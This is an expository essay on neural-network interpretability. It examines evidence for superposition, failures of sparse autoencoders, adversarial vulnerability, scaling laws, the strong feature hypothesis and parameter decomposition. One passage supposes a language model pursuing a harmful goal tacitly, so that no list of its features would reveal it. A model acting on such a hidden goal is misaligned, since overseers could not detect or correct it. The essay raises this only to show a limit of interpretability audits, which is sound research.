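Latents were also worse at detecting concepts than five methods that learn from labeled examples. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested latents in conditions that might favor them, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Logistic regression on the plain activations did better on average in every condition, although latents did better on some individual datasets. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had published more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, also reported negative results on practical tasks.

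Some of the gap came from how researchers chose the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) repeated the steering comparison of Wu and colleagues but used examples to help choose and label latents, instead of relying on automatic labels. Steering with latents then came close to a fine-tuning method, though prompting was still better. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a search algorithm to find the active latents in a dictionary separately for each input, whereas an autoencoder uses a fixed formula. They report that this method beat probes on the plain activations of Pythia-70M in tests of concept detection, and beat TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets they tried with Gemma 2 2B.

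These comparisons between probes and autoencoders provide little evidence about whether superposition exists. A probe is trained on labels for a particular concept, while an autoencoder has to cover everything the layer represents with a limited dictionary. The comparisons also don't measure the autoencoder's main attraction, which is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label. But such results do more to weaken an assumption that is justified by its usefulness, and Templeton and colleagues had described features and superposition as a pragmatically useful theory.

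### A failed tool or a failed theory

Several of the results clearly concern only the autoencoder, not how a network stores its features. Absorption arises even with two features at right angles, which are not in superposition, and splitting arises with two clusters in 100 dimensions.

Autoencoders can also fail on data that certainly contain superposition. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right number of latents and the right sparsity. Three of the four types explained about two thirds of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one of these found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. The compressed-sensing bound for the toy model implies that such data need about 3,200 × 0.00625 × ln 160 ≈ 100 dimensions, ignoring the unknown constant, so this layer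 held about as many directions as it could at that sparsity. TopK's success shows that the directions could still be recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, TopK found 43% of the features and the other types found 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

To locate the fault more exactly, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data in which only some combinations of concepts occurred. The autoencoders did badly on new combinations. Their encoders compute all the latents in a single step, so the researchers tried running a search for each input instead. This didn't solve the problem as long as they kept the autoencoder's dictionary, but with the true dictionary the same search was almost perfect at every problem size they tested. Most of the directions in the learned dictionary were wrong. Classical dictionary-learning methods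 did better on small problems but also failed as the number of concepts grew.

They conclude that the failures of autoencoders are "not an indictment of the superposition hypothesis". This is logically right, because they attribute the failures to the encoder in their introduction and to the dictionary after their experiments, and neither explanation counts against the hypothesis. They built superposition into their data, so the experiments could show that a bad dictionary is enough to cause such failures, but not that it causes them in language models.

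If dictionary learning fails even when superposition is true, then unreadable, unstable or useless latents can't refute superposition. But the same reasoning limits how much readable latents can support it, because a researcher who counts them as evidence and blames the method for every bad dictionary will never record a result against the hypothesis.

A failed search would count as evidence against superposition only if the method first succeeded on artificial data that resemble a language model's activations in size, crowding and frequency, and then found no more reproducible directions in the language model than the layer has dimensions. No method has yet met the first condition. Conjecture responded to its mismatch in 2022 by suspecting the artificial data. That response becomes less reasonable as such data improve, and benchmarks like that of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are a step towards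 ruling it out.

Superposition can also be tested by comparing linear probes with nonlinear methods, and a failure there could not be blamed on a learned dictionary. According to the formulas that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use, a layer that stores a million concepts with 100 active at once needs about 920 dimensions if a nonlinear method reads them, but about 20,000 if a linear probe must be able to read every concept in every combination. Many transformers have about 4,000 dimensions, which by the same formulas is enough for linear reading only if fewer than about 40 concepts are active at once. If such a transformer stored a million concepts with 100 active, linear probes should therefore fail on some unfamiliar combinations, while a good nonlinear method should not. If linear probes kept working with far more than 40 concepts active, the layer could not be storing a million concepts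 in this way. It could still have a milder degree of superposition, because the formulas ignore constant factors and describe the worst case, in which every combination has to work. If nonlinear methods were reliably better on new combinations in large models, that would be more specific evidence for superposition than readable latents are. The gains on Pythia-70M suggest this, but they come from one very small model and one kind of test.

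## What superposition predicts beyond polysemantic neurons, 2022 to 2026

Olah and colleagues proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, so finding more such neurons adds little support, and explaining something it was not proposed to explain would add more. Since 2022 researchers have argued that superposition also explains why tiny changes to an image can fool a network and why larger language models make fewer errors. They have also worked out which features should overlap and how many a layer can hold.

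Researchers had known about adversarial examples since 2013 and the effect of size since 2020, and by Lakatos's original standard a theory gets little credit for explaining known facts. A milder standard gives credit if the theory wasn't built using those facts. Superposition can meet that standard if its explanation doesn't need extra assumptions chosen to make it fit.

### Small changes that fool a network

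An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people would still give it the same label, but a network does not. Szegedy and colleagues reported such images in the same 2013 paper that compared neurons with random directions.

Superposition gives a reason to expect adversarial examples. On ordinary inputs few features are active, so interference between them stays small. An attacker can change many features at once, each by an amount too small to notice, and choose the changes so that the resulting errors add up in the same direction.

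In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested how vulnerable their toy model was to adversarial examples. For each feature, they calculated the most damaging input change of a fixed size, and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension, a result that follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If all feature directions have length one and the ReLU is ignored, the largest squared error that an input change of size one can cause in a feature's reading is the sum of its direction's squared overlaps with every direction, including itself. For five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, this sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 2.5, which matches the 2.5 features per dimension. They also noted that there were compelling theories of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

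Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what the attacks should look like. In their artificial task, an input lists some evidence for each of several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then reads off a score for each class. Both steps are weighted sums, so the best small change δ for turning one answer into another is

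δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (w_new − w_old)

Here Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_old and w_new are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The attacker changes each input in proportion to how far its direction points from the old class towards the new one.

Suppose that five classes share two dimensions as a pentagon, in the order A to E, and that an input has one unit of evidence for A and none for the others. An attacker who wants the answer B should change it like this:

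| Class | Evidence before | Evidence after | Network's score before | Network's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| C | 0 | 0.24 | −0.81 | −0.21 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| E | 0 | −0.24 | 0.31 | −0.29 |

The evidence still favors A by a wide margin, but the network now outputs B. The attack changes C and E the most, though neither is relevant to the choice between A and B. If each class had its own dimension, the best attack would change only A and B, and the network would output B only once B had more evidence than A.

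Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with attacks from a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that raises the network's error fastest. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, while random directions scored about 0. In any linear network, crowded or not, the formula gives the direction in which the new class gains most on the old one, and a method that increases the error as fast as possible should find it. The high similarity is therefore weaker evidence than the control experiment, in which the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. There, the network gave each class its own direction, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

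Stevinson and colleagues also addressed the old puzzle of why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If attacks exploit overlaps between features, they should transfer only between networks with similar overlaps. The researchers varied how often classes appeared together in the data. When classes were independent, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs, 33% did. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbors often appeared together, every network learned the same cycle and 98% of attacks transferred. The prediction was specific and could have failed, although the researchers built the setting to show the effect.

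Real image classifiers fit this account less well. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers (transformers that classify images) with a narrow layer just before the output, and tested whether the overlaps among the class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes it did not target. In one attack that made the model classify a truck as a car, the altered pixels also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse". On a dataset with ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, whereas in the artificial task they had vanished once there were as many dimensions as classes. Something other than crowding in the last layer must therefore make those classifiers vulnerable. It could be superposition in earlier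 layers, which the study did not measure, or something unrelated. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

### Whether robust training reduces superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. If so, they reasoned, changing either a model's superposition or its vulnerability should affect the other. In toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability. Training the models on adversarial examples, the usual defense, lowered the number of features per dimension and halved the average interference. However, vulnerability dipped where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the adversarially trained models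 were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis guessed that how features overlap matters, as well as how much.

Gorton and Lewis could not repeat the experiment on a full-sized network because nobody knows how to control superposition in one. Instead, they took versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths, and fitted sparse autoencoders to each. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They inferred that robust versions have less superposition, since superposition makes reconstruction harder. They could think of no other explanation, and argued on Popperian grounds that the hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result even if somebody finds another explanation later.

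For Popper, a successful prediction supports a hypothesis only if the result would be unlikely were the hypothesis false. This result may not be unlikely without superposition. Robust training teaches a network to ignore fine detail in images, so its activations may carry less information. An autoencoder can reconstruct simpler activations more easily whether or not they contain overlapping features.

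Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested the same prediction with a different measure. They too started from a sparse autoencoder, but counted how many latents a layer effectively uses. If pᵢ is latent i's share of all the activation in the dictionary, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one latent has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means that some features must share neurons. In toy models with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the models' weights.

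Robust training sometimes raised the number of effective features. Bereska and colleagues had argued that it should always lower this number if superposition causes vulnerability. On two-class tasks the number rose to as much as twice its original value, while on ten-class tasks it fell by up to 60%. Narrow networks lost features and wide ones gained them, and in a ResNet-18 the deeper layers gained up to four times as many. They concluded that a network with spare capacity adds defensive features, while one without it discards some.

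This explanation fits most of their data, although they list exceptions. But it allows robust training to either increase or decrease superposition, so it predicts less than the claim it replaces unless someone can say beforehand how much capacity a task requires. The measure may also be unreliable, because the count depends on the autoencoder's settings, and Bereska and colleagues advise using it only to compare networks under identical settings. Gorton and Lewis used a different proxy and different images, so their results on the two ResNets may not contradict those of Bereska and colleagues.

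### Why larger models make fewer errors

As a language model grows, its loss (the average error of its predictions) falls roughly as a power law, so each doubling in size removes about the same share of the error that a larger model could avoid. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived such a law from superposition, using a version of the toy model in which some features are more common than others.

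Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, can be used to control superposition. With strong weight decay, a layer of m dimensions stores roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. The loss then depends on how often the dropped features occur. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). With other frequency patterns, the loss may not follow a power law.

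When Liu and colleagues reversed the rule, so that it pushed every feature's direction towards length one, the layer stored all the features and the loss came from their overlaps. In a layer of width m, a direction of length one has m coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so the squares average 1/m. Two unrelated directions therefore have a squared overlap of about 1/m. The squared error that one feature causes in the reading of another is proportional to this overlap, so doubling the width halves the loss. In the toy model this held for many frequency patterns, but the loss fell faster for steep ones.

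To test the idea on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. The last matrix in a language model has one row per token, and they took these rows as the feature directions. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' loss with the formula

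L = C / m^a + constant

and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models they calculated 0.88 ± 0.06.

Many earlier theories of scaling predict the right exponent only if the data has the right frequency pattern, while the superposition account comes close without that condition. However, both measured exponents fall short of 1 by about twice their stated uncertainty. The overlap result is also limited support, because the vectors for 50,000 tokens can't all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions, and random rows would have squared overlaps of 1/m too. The loss could still have a different source.

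Wider models also tend to have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in those layers adds errors, and they have to assume that this part of the loss shrinks at a similar rate. At least one other theory derives a loss inversely proportional to width without superposition, because redundant weights average out their noise, though it applies mainly to models with more weights than they need. Tokens are units that the designers chose, and this study didn't measure the kinds of features that the circuits program hoped to find, such as "legal language" or "a curve".

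Liu and colleagues draw one new prediction from the account, that training methods which encourage superposition would let small models match larger ones. They cite an existing architecture that keeps its vectors at length one and trains faster, but they interpreted that result after the fact. A better test would be to train language models of the same width with different amounts of superposition.

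### Features that occur together

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argued that features can share neurons only if they seldom occur on the same input, and work on the toy model later added exceptions for crowded layers. Part of Stevinson and colleagues' experiment supports the original idea. When classes came in pairs that appeared together, the networks represented the two classes in each pair at right angles, so they didn't interfere.

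In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that related features can cluster together instead of spreading apart. Each feature was the presence of one of the 10,000 most common words (leaving out words like "the") in a chunk of Wikipedia text, so the features were known, but how often they occurred together came from real text. They trained a toy-model autoencoder with a ReLU to compress these word lists to between 200 and 1,000 dimensions. In the most compressed version, the twelve months lay in a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" lay near "December".

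Interference between two words that usually appear together can be useful, although the earlier reasoning had assumed that it only does harm. Each word can help to reconstruct the other, as in the shared direction that McGrath had found best for two features that are often active. If "December" and "Christmas" share a direction, the readings are wrong only when one word appears without the other, which is rare.

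Sharing also lets the layer use smaller weights. If the layer keeps every word distinct and relies on the ReLU to remove the interference, the squared lengths of the directions add up to about the number of words, here 10,000. If it relies on the correlations alone, they add up to the number of dimensions. This explains why the clusters weakened when the layer had 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The circle of twelve artificial features described above appeared only when the layer had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they were at right angles.

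In the one test that used real co-occurrence and known features, features that overlapped positively tended to occur together more often than others, which contradicts the prediction as Olah and colleagues stated it. The test used lists of words in a small autoencoder, not the features of a language model. The findings from language models only resemble this result: months lie on circles, and latents with related meanings have similar directions. Testing the prediction there would require measuring how often pairs of features occur together and comparing that with their overlap, which neither study did.

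In the toy model, features that occur together can lie at right angles, side by side or merged, depending on crowding. In later accounts, the arrangement also depends on how strongly the features are correlated and how the network was trained. These conditions lead to definite predictions when the features are known, but in a language model researchers have to estimate all of the conditions, so almost any arrangement could be made to fit the theory.

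Researchers use the word "superposition" loosely, and experiments on weight decay give an example. Liu and colleagues counted how many features a layer stores, and by that measure weight decay reduced superposition in the scaling experiments. Stevinson and colleagues found that more weight decay reduced the effective dimensions of an image classifier's activations from 29 to 6, and they described the resulting overlaps as a sign of more superposition. Both uses are reasonable, but the number of features and the amount of overlap can change in opposite directions.

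### How many features a layer can hold

The answer depends on what the rest of the network has to do with the features. Suppose a layer represents n features, k of them active at a time. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) compares the widths required for different ways of reading the features. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a million features with 100 active, again ignoring constant factors.

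| How later layers read the features | Width needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A search that looks for the best combination separately for each input | k log(n/k) | about 920 |
| Fixed weighted sums that work on almost all inputs | k log n | about 1,400 |
| Fixed weighted sums that work for every possible combination | between k² log(n/k) / log k and k² log n | about 20,000 to 140,000 |

The last two rows differ because of how errors from overlapping features add up. In a layer of m dimensions, two unrelated directions overlap by about 1/√m, so each active feature adds an error of about that size when another feature is read. On a typical input, the errors from k active features partly cancel and total about √(k/m), so m has to grow in proportion to k to keep the total small. In the worst combination, which an adversarial attack searches for, the errors all have the same sign and total k/√m,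 so m has to grow in proportion to k².

The constants matter in practice. Vompa's formula for the middle row is

m ≥ (2k / ε²) × ln(2n / δ)

where ε is the largest error allowed in any reading and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With a million features and 100 active, keeping every error below 0.5 with 99% probability takes about 15,000 dimensions, not 1,400. A layer of 4,000 dimensions could manage about 26 active features. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, a closely related approximation predicted the rate of failure well when failures were rare. But the formula and the simulations both use randomly chosen directions, and training does not choose directions at random.

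Later layers also have to calculate with the features, which is harder than storing them. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that for certain families of yes-or-no tasks with few active inputs, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. Intuitively, the network's weights have to specify which task it performs, while a layer that only stores answers doesn't have to. The toy model had shown that networks can learn to calculate absolute values in superposition, but such calculation takes more neurons than the storage formulas suggest.

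Nobody yet knows whether trained language models come close to any of these limits, because nobody knows n or k for a real layer. Bereska and colleagues studied much smaller transformers that reverse or sort short lists. As they narrowed the layers, the number of effective features per dimension rose to about one and stayed there, and further narrowing made the models fail. They had hoped to see several levels of superposition, and suggested that these tasks lack it because they use the same features on nearly every input. The toy model does predict no superposition in that case, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

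The limits also affect the search for features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder finds the active latents with one round of weighted sums, so it falls in the lower two rows of the table. Vompa points out that transformers could in principle do the kind of search in the first row. If they do, they could pack features too densely for an ordinary autoencoder to recover.

### Counting features inside a trained model

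Nobody appears to have directly measured more features than dimensions inside a trained language model. Gorton and Lewis write that there is no direct way to measure superposition in real models. Bereska and colleagues come closest to a count, in Pythia-70M. For one MLP layer, they report 5,600 effective features in one passage and 10,000 in another, which they describe as 20 per neuron. Both figures are well above the number of dimensions, but they come from an autoencoder's latents, and a larger autoencoder may split one feature into many.

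Llama 3 8B's output layer computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions, so the token directions have to overlap. Stevinson and colleagues call this a clear illustration of superposition. But the designers fixed both numbers before training, and the layer only has to favor the right next token. It doesn't have to store 128,000 separate facts about the text.

Comparisons between networks also provide indirect evidence of superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) showed that two networks with the same features can look unrelated if they compress those features differently. For random compressions of n features into m dimensions, two common similarity scores are about m/(m + n − 2), which is only 0.09 for 5,000 features in 500 dimensions. If this happens in real networks, comparing two networks' autoencoder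 latents should give a higher score than comparing their raw activations, and in pretrained vision and language models it did. Rotation can't explain the difference, since rotating a network's activations leaves both scores unchanged. But autoencoders discard part of the activations, and if that part varies most between networks, the scores would rise even without superposition.

A direct measurement of superposition would start from a definition like that of Shi and colleagues, who count how many features per dimension a given type of decoder can read back with a given error. Researchers could label several thousand properties of text and use those as the features, which would avoid relying on a dictionary. If the properties are uncorrelated, linear probes on m activations can explain at most m properties' worth of variance in total, so with 2,000 properties and 512 dimensions they could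 explain no more than 26% of the variance on average. If adding a simple threshold to each probe recovered nearly all 2,000 properties, the layer would be holding more features than it has dimensions.

The properties would have to occur in many combinations. The seven days of the week would pass the test in a plane, because only one of them applies at a time, although they may be a single feature. The compound words that Gurnee and colleagues used have the same weakness. Researchers would also have to show that the model uses the properties, by changing activations along the directions they found and checking that its behavior changed accordingly. The largest obstacle is probably labeling, since Gurnee and colleagues probed a little over 100 properties and this test would need thousands that vary independently.

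## The dispute over refinement or protection, 2024 to 2026

Nobody has directly counted the features in a trained language model, and researchers still disagree about what the circuits program has established. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by 27 authors, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", because polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition and dictionary learning can find readable directions in layers without superposition. In the same chapter, however, they assume the hypothesis is true when they describe sparse autoencoders as recovering millions of distinct features from shared activation spaces, and when they discuss redesigning networks so that nobody has to take apart their "superposed activations".

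The program's critics include two researchers who have worked on sparse autoencoders themselves, Lewis Smith and Lee Sharkey.

### A weak hypothesis and a strong one

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated claims that researchers often run together. He belonged to Google DeepMind's interpretability team but was giving his own views. He called a direction in activation space an "atom", so that "feature" could mean only what the network represents, and distinguished three claims:

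- The weak linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some or many features as directions.
- The strong linear representation hypothesis is that they represent all or nearly all features this way.
- The monosemanticity assumption is that each of these directions has a single meaning, which a person can understand without knowing the rest of the network.

Smith thought there was considerable evidence for the weak hypothesis. He doubted the other two claims, which he took to imply that a long enough list of features would describe a model completely. He called this view the strong feature hypothesis. Superposition does not depend on it, because a layer can use overlapping directions whether or not everything it represents is a direction.

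He inferred the strong feature hypothesis from what researchers did, and wasn't sure that any of them firmly held it. Elhage and colleagues had proposed listing a model's features to check whether it was safe, and researchers routinely ranked dictionaries by how many of their latents a person could interpret. He also could not read a diagram that Olah and colleagues published in July 2024 as anything but a statement of the hypothesis. What researchers do is weak evidence of what they believe, because someone can catalog features as a useful start without expecting to finish. But the safety plan does need the strong hypothesis, because a researcher who concludes that a model has no harmful feature when none is on the list is assuming that the list is complete.

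Smith's first objection was that nobody knows what a single meaning is. "Dog" covers many breeds, so a network might have a feature for dogs, one for each breed, or both. He also imagined a network that represents colored shapes with three directions for colors and three for shapes. An autoencoder with room for more latents might learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". The sparsity penalty favors the nine for the same reason it causes absorption. Leask and colleagues later found that many latents look like combinations, which fits this prediction.

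His other objection was that a direction can have an exact role but no meaning that a reader of the text would recognize. If a network repeats some step, one direction might count the repetitions. Someone who looked at the passages that activate it would find no pattern and might discard it as uninterpretable. Smith had seen a milder case in small Pythia models, where some latents seemed to mark whether a noun was singular or plural in the sentences he was studying, but looked more specific when judged by the passages that activated them most.

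### The regress argument

Smith concluded that at some point a network must do things without containing a representation of the rule it follows. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, from whom he took this idea, called it tacit representation. If a network recognizes Arabic by using a feature for Arabic, something still has to determine when that feature is active, and it matters whether this is only a check for Arabic letters or also takes account of grammar. If the explanation is always another feature, the chain of explanations never ends.

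Smith's example was the rule for moving a knight in chess. A network can follow the rule without a "knights move in an L" feature. Suppose it has 64 features for where a knight stands and 64 for where it could land. A knight has 336 possible moves over all the starting squares of an empty board, so 336 positive weights between the two sets would be enough. The rule is in the pattern of the weights, so a list of the 128 features would not reveal it.

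The regress argument refutes the idea that listing features is enough to explain a network, but not the claims of *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues had also said that weights connect features into circuits, and a chain of circuits ends at the pixels or tokens of the input. Smith went further and suggested that circuits might come first and only sometimes produce features as a byproduct of what they compute. That would contradict the claim that features are the fundamental units, but the regress argument doesn't establish it. It shows only that some of what a network does must be tacit, not how much.

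Smith took his examples of mostly tacit behavior from outside language models. The chess program AlphaZero gets much of its strength from searching through possible continuations, so it may contain no explicit reason for choosing one move over another. Many animals act as though they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, without representing that goal anywhere. Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. But if a model pursued a harmful goal in this tacit way, no list of its features would include the goal.

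In a later review of his own essay, Smith said that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He thought the regress had probably always been fatal to versions that assume monosemanticity, and that a view once extremely widespread had become much less so. His conclusion goes a little further than the argument supports. The regress shows that "a list of features describes the model" does not follow from "every feature is a readable direction", but every feature could still be a readable direction. The evidence against that comes from experiments, such as those that found circular representations.

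### How a vague claim escapes

Smith credited the strong feature hypothesis with being easy to contradict. In the discussion below his essay, he cited the circles that Engels and colleagues had found as evidence that features can't all be one-dimensional. He expected that defenders could still describe the circles in terms of one-dimensional features "by adding a lot of epicycles", the extra circles that ancient astronomers used to make their models fit the planets' motions. They could also rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, which he called a common move and one that makes a hypothesis hard to disprove.

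Smith also described a testable prediction, that if a network has a fixed set of features, a wide enough or well enough tuned dictionary should converge on it. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Since then, some dictionaries have converged on features that researchers built into artificial data, but dictionaries trained on a language model have converged only partly.

Barez and colleagues define a feature broadly, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. They say they want to stay neutral about the form a feature takes, so a neuron, a direction, a plane or a curve can qualify. The definition still excludes concepts that a network handles only tacitly, because these have no such structure. It also excludes structures that can be changed without affecting the relevant behavior.

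However, the definition doesn't say how to count features, even though they define superposition as a model encoding many more features than it has dimensions. It therefore leaves open whether a circle representing the months is one feature or twelve features in superposition.

### Two waves and a crisis

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey (2025) explained the program's history through the work of Thomas Kuhn, a philosopher and historian of science. In Kuhn's account, researchers who share a paradigm (a set of concepts, methods and standards) use it to solve puzzles while unsolved anomalies build up. Eventually they enter a crisis and question their basic assumptions. The crisis ends when most of them move to a new paradigm that deals with the anomalies better.

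Sharkey argued that the field had inherited its paradigm from neuroscience and had passed through smaller paradigms within it, which he called waves. In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could make a contribution just by showing that networks contained interpretable structure. Polysemantic neurons caused the crisis that ended this wave. The second wave began in 2022 with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, and sparse dictionaries became its main method. By 2025 Sharkey thought it was in crisis too, because the field had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and because dictionaries split and absorbed features and gave mixed results on practical tasks. He thought the negative results that Google DeepMind's team reported in March 2025 had been decisive in shaping the field's mood.

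A crisis in Kuhn's sense depends partly on researchers' mood, and Sharkey warned that his account was vague and subjective. His list of anomalies also combines problems with the method, such as absorption, and problems with the hypothesis, so the method could be in crisis even if the hypothesis is not.

The account is more useful on where superposition came from. Since perhaps 1998, neuroscientists had described brain cells that respond to several unrelated things, under the name "mixed selectivity", and they already had sparse coding. Polysemantic neurons were therefore an anomaly mainly for researchers who expected one feature per neuron. This counts somewhat in favor of superposition, because Olah and colleagues did not have to invent it just to explain those neurons. It also means part of the second wave's success was rediscovering known ideas.

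Kuhn's terms describe when researchers abandon an old claim, but not whether they kept it too long. Lakatos's terms are designed to judge that, and they fit Sharkey's history easily, although he does not use them. In Sharkey's account, the claim that features are the units appeared near the end of the first wave and survived that wave's crisis, but researchers came to think that directions, rather than neurons, carry features. In Lakatos's terms, this changed the protective belt and left the hard core intact. Sharkey's proposal for a third wave would replace the hard core.

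### Mechanisms as the units

Sharkey's alternative was parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights into mechanisms instead of dividing its activations into features. A mechanism is a part of the weights that does one job, and Sharkey redefined a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. On this view, mechanisms are the fundamental units.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a group that included Sharkey, applied the idea to the small language model mentioned earlier. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum:

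W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term measures how far the layer's input lies along the direction V and adds a proportional amount of the direction U to the output. Δ is whatever the other terms leave out. For example, suppose a layer with two inputs has the weights (0.6, 0.8) for its first output and (−0.8, 0.6) for its second. The input (3, 4), which represents a cat, gives the outputs 5 and 0, and the input (−4, 3), which represents a car, gives 0 and 5. The matrix can be divided into a part that produces the first output and a part that produces the second. Deleting the second part whenever the input is a cat would not change the outputs.

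Real weight matrices don't divide so neatly, so the researchers found the parts through training. A separate network estimated how necessary each part was for each token, and a penalty kept these estimates low. The researchers then removed the parts estimated to be unnecessary, wholly or partly and in many combinations, and adjusted the decomposition so that the model's predictions changed as little as possible. They also searched for the combinations that changed the predictions most.

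Testing many combinations matters because removing everything at once can hide a mistake. If one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both has no effect, but removing either one alone changes the output by 3, so both are necessary. The stricter test also rules out a decomposition that memorizes the training data by giving each example its own part. It could reproduce every training output, but switching on the parts that belong to other examples would make the output wrong.

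Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use by one measure. On average, 205 were necessary for a given token. They compared the decomposed model's prediction loss with the loss of the original model at earlier stages of its training:

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
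| All parts except the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary parts removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the parts rated above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Many parts were easy to describe. In one attention layer, for example, one part responded to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". The researchers also found a pair of parts that made the model attend to recent tokens. This pair worked across several attention heads, so studying the heads one by one would have shown only pieces of the behavior.

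Changing a single part made the model complete emoticons with the letter "o". The example was deliberately favorable, and standard fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

The decomposition was much less reliable under hostile tests. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the model's predictions by 0.83, where 0 means no change. A 320-step search changed them by 40, even though it altered only parts that were supposed to be unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to pass every such test, because an extensive search can combine small amounts of interference in unused parts of the network. They have no firm rule for how much robustness to require, so it is unclear when a failed test should count against a decomposition.

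### The old scheme with weights

Adam Shai, another researcher, replied to Sharkey that decomposing weights did not sound very different from decomposing activations. He rewrote part of Sharkey's argument as a case for a new paradigm called "activation decomposition", which was roughly what the field was already doing. Sharkey answered that he had not called his method a new paradigm, and that it resembled the second wave because he had designed it to solve the second wave's problems. He still expected it to reduce confusion over words such as "feature" and "circuit".

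The 2026 results partly support Shai. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues also produces a long list of parts, assumes that few are needed at a time, and relies on penalties to choose among the many possible lists. It allows more parts than a matrix has rows or columns so that it can find mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

Polysemanticity reappeared even in some decompositions, where one part seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input lay in the positive or negative direction along its V. The researchers responded by adding a penalty on parts that are needed often. This response has the same form as the step from polysemantic neurons to superposition, though most researchers would call it ordinary debugging. In both cases, a unit turned out to mix two things, and researchers kept the idea of such units but changed how they looked for them.

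When a network's weights are decomposed, the parts and the remainder must add up to the actual weights, a constraint that dictionaries lack. A dictionary can keep growing, but when Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to four times as many parts, the number in use stayed roughly the same. One commenter objected to Sharkey that the method might still leave a large remainder that nobody can explain. In the 2026 model, leaving out the remainder raised the loss by only about 0.01, so the remainder did little in normal operation. But the model was tiny by current standards, and the parts could still fail to match how it computes.

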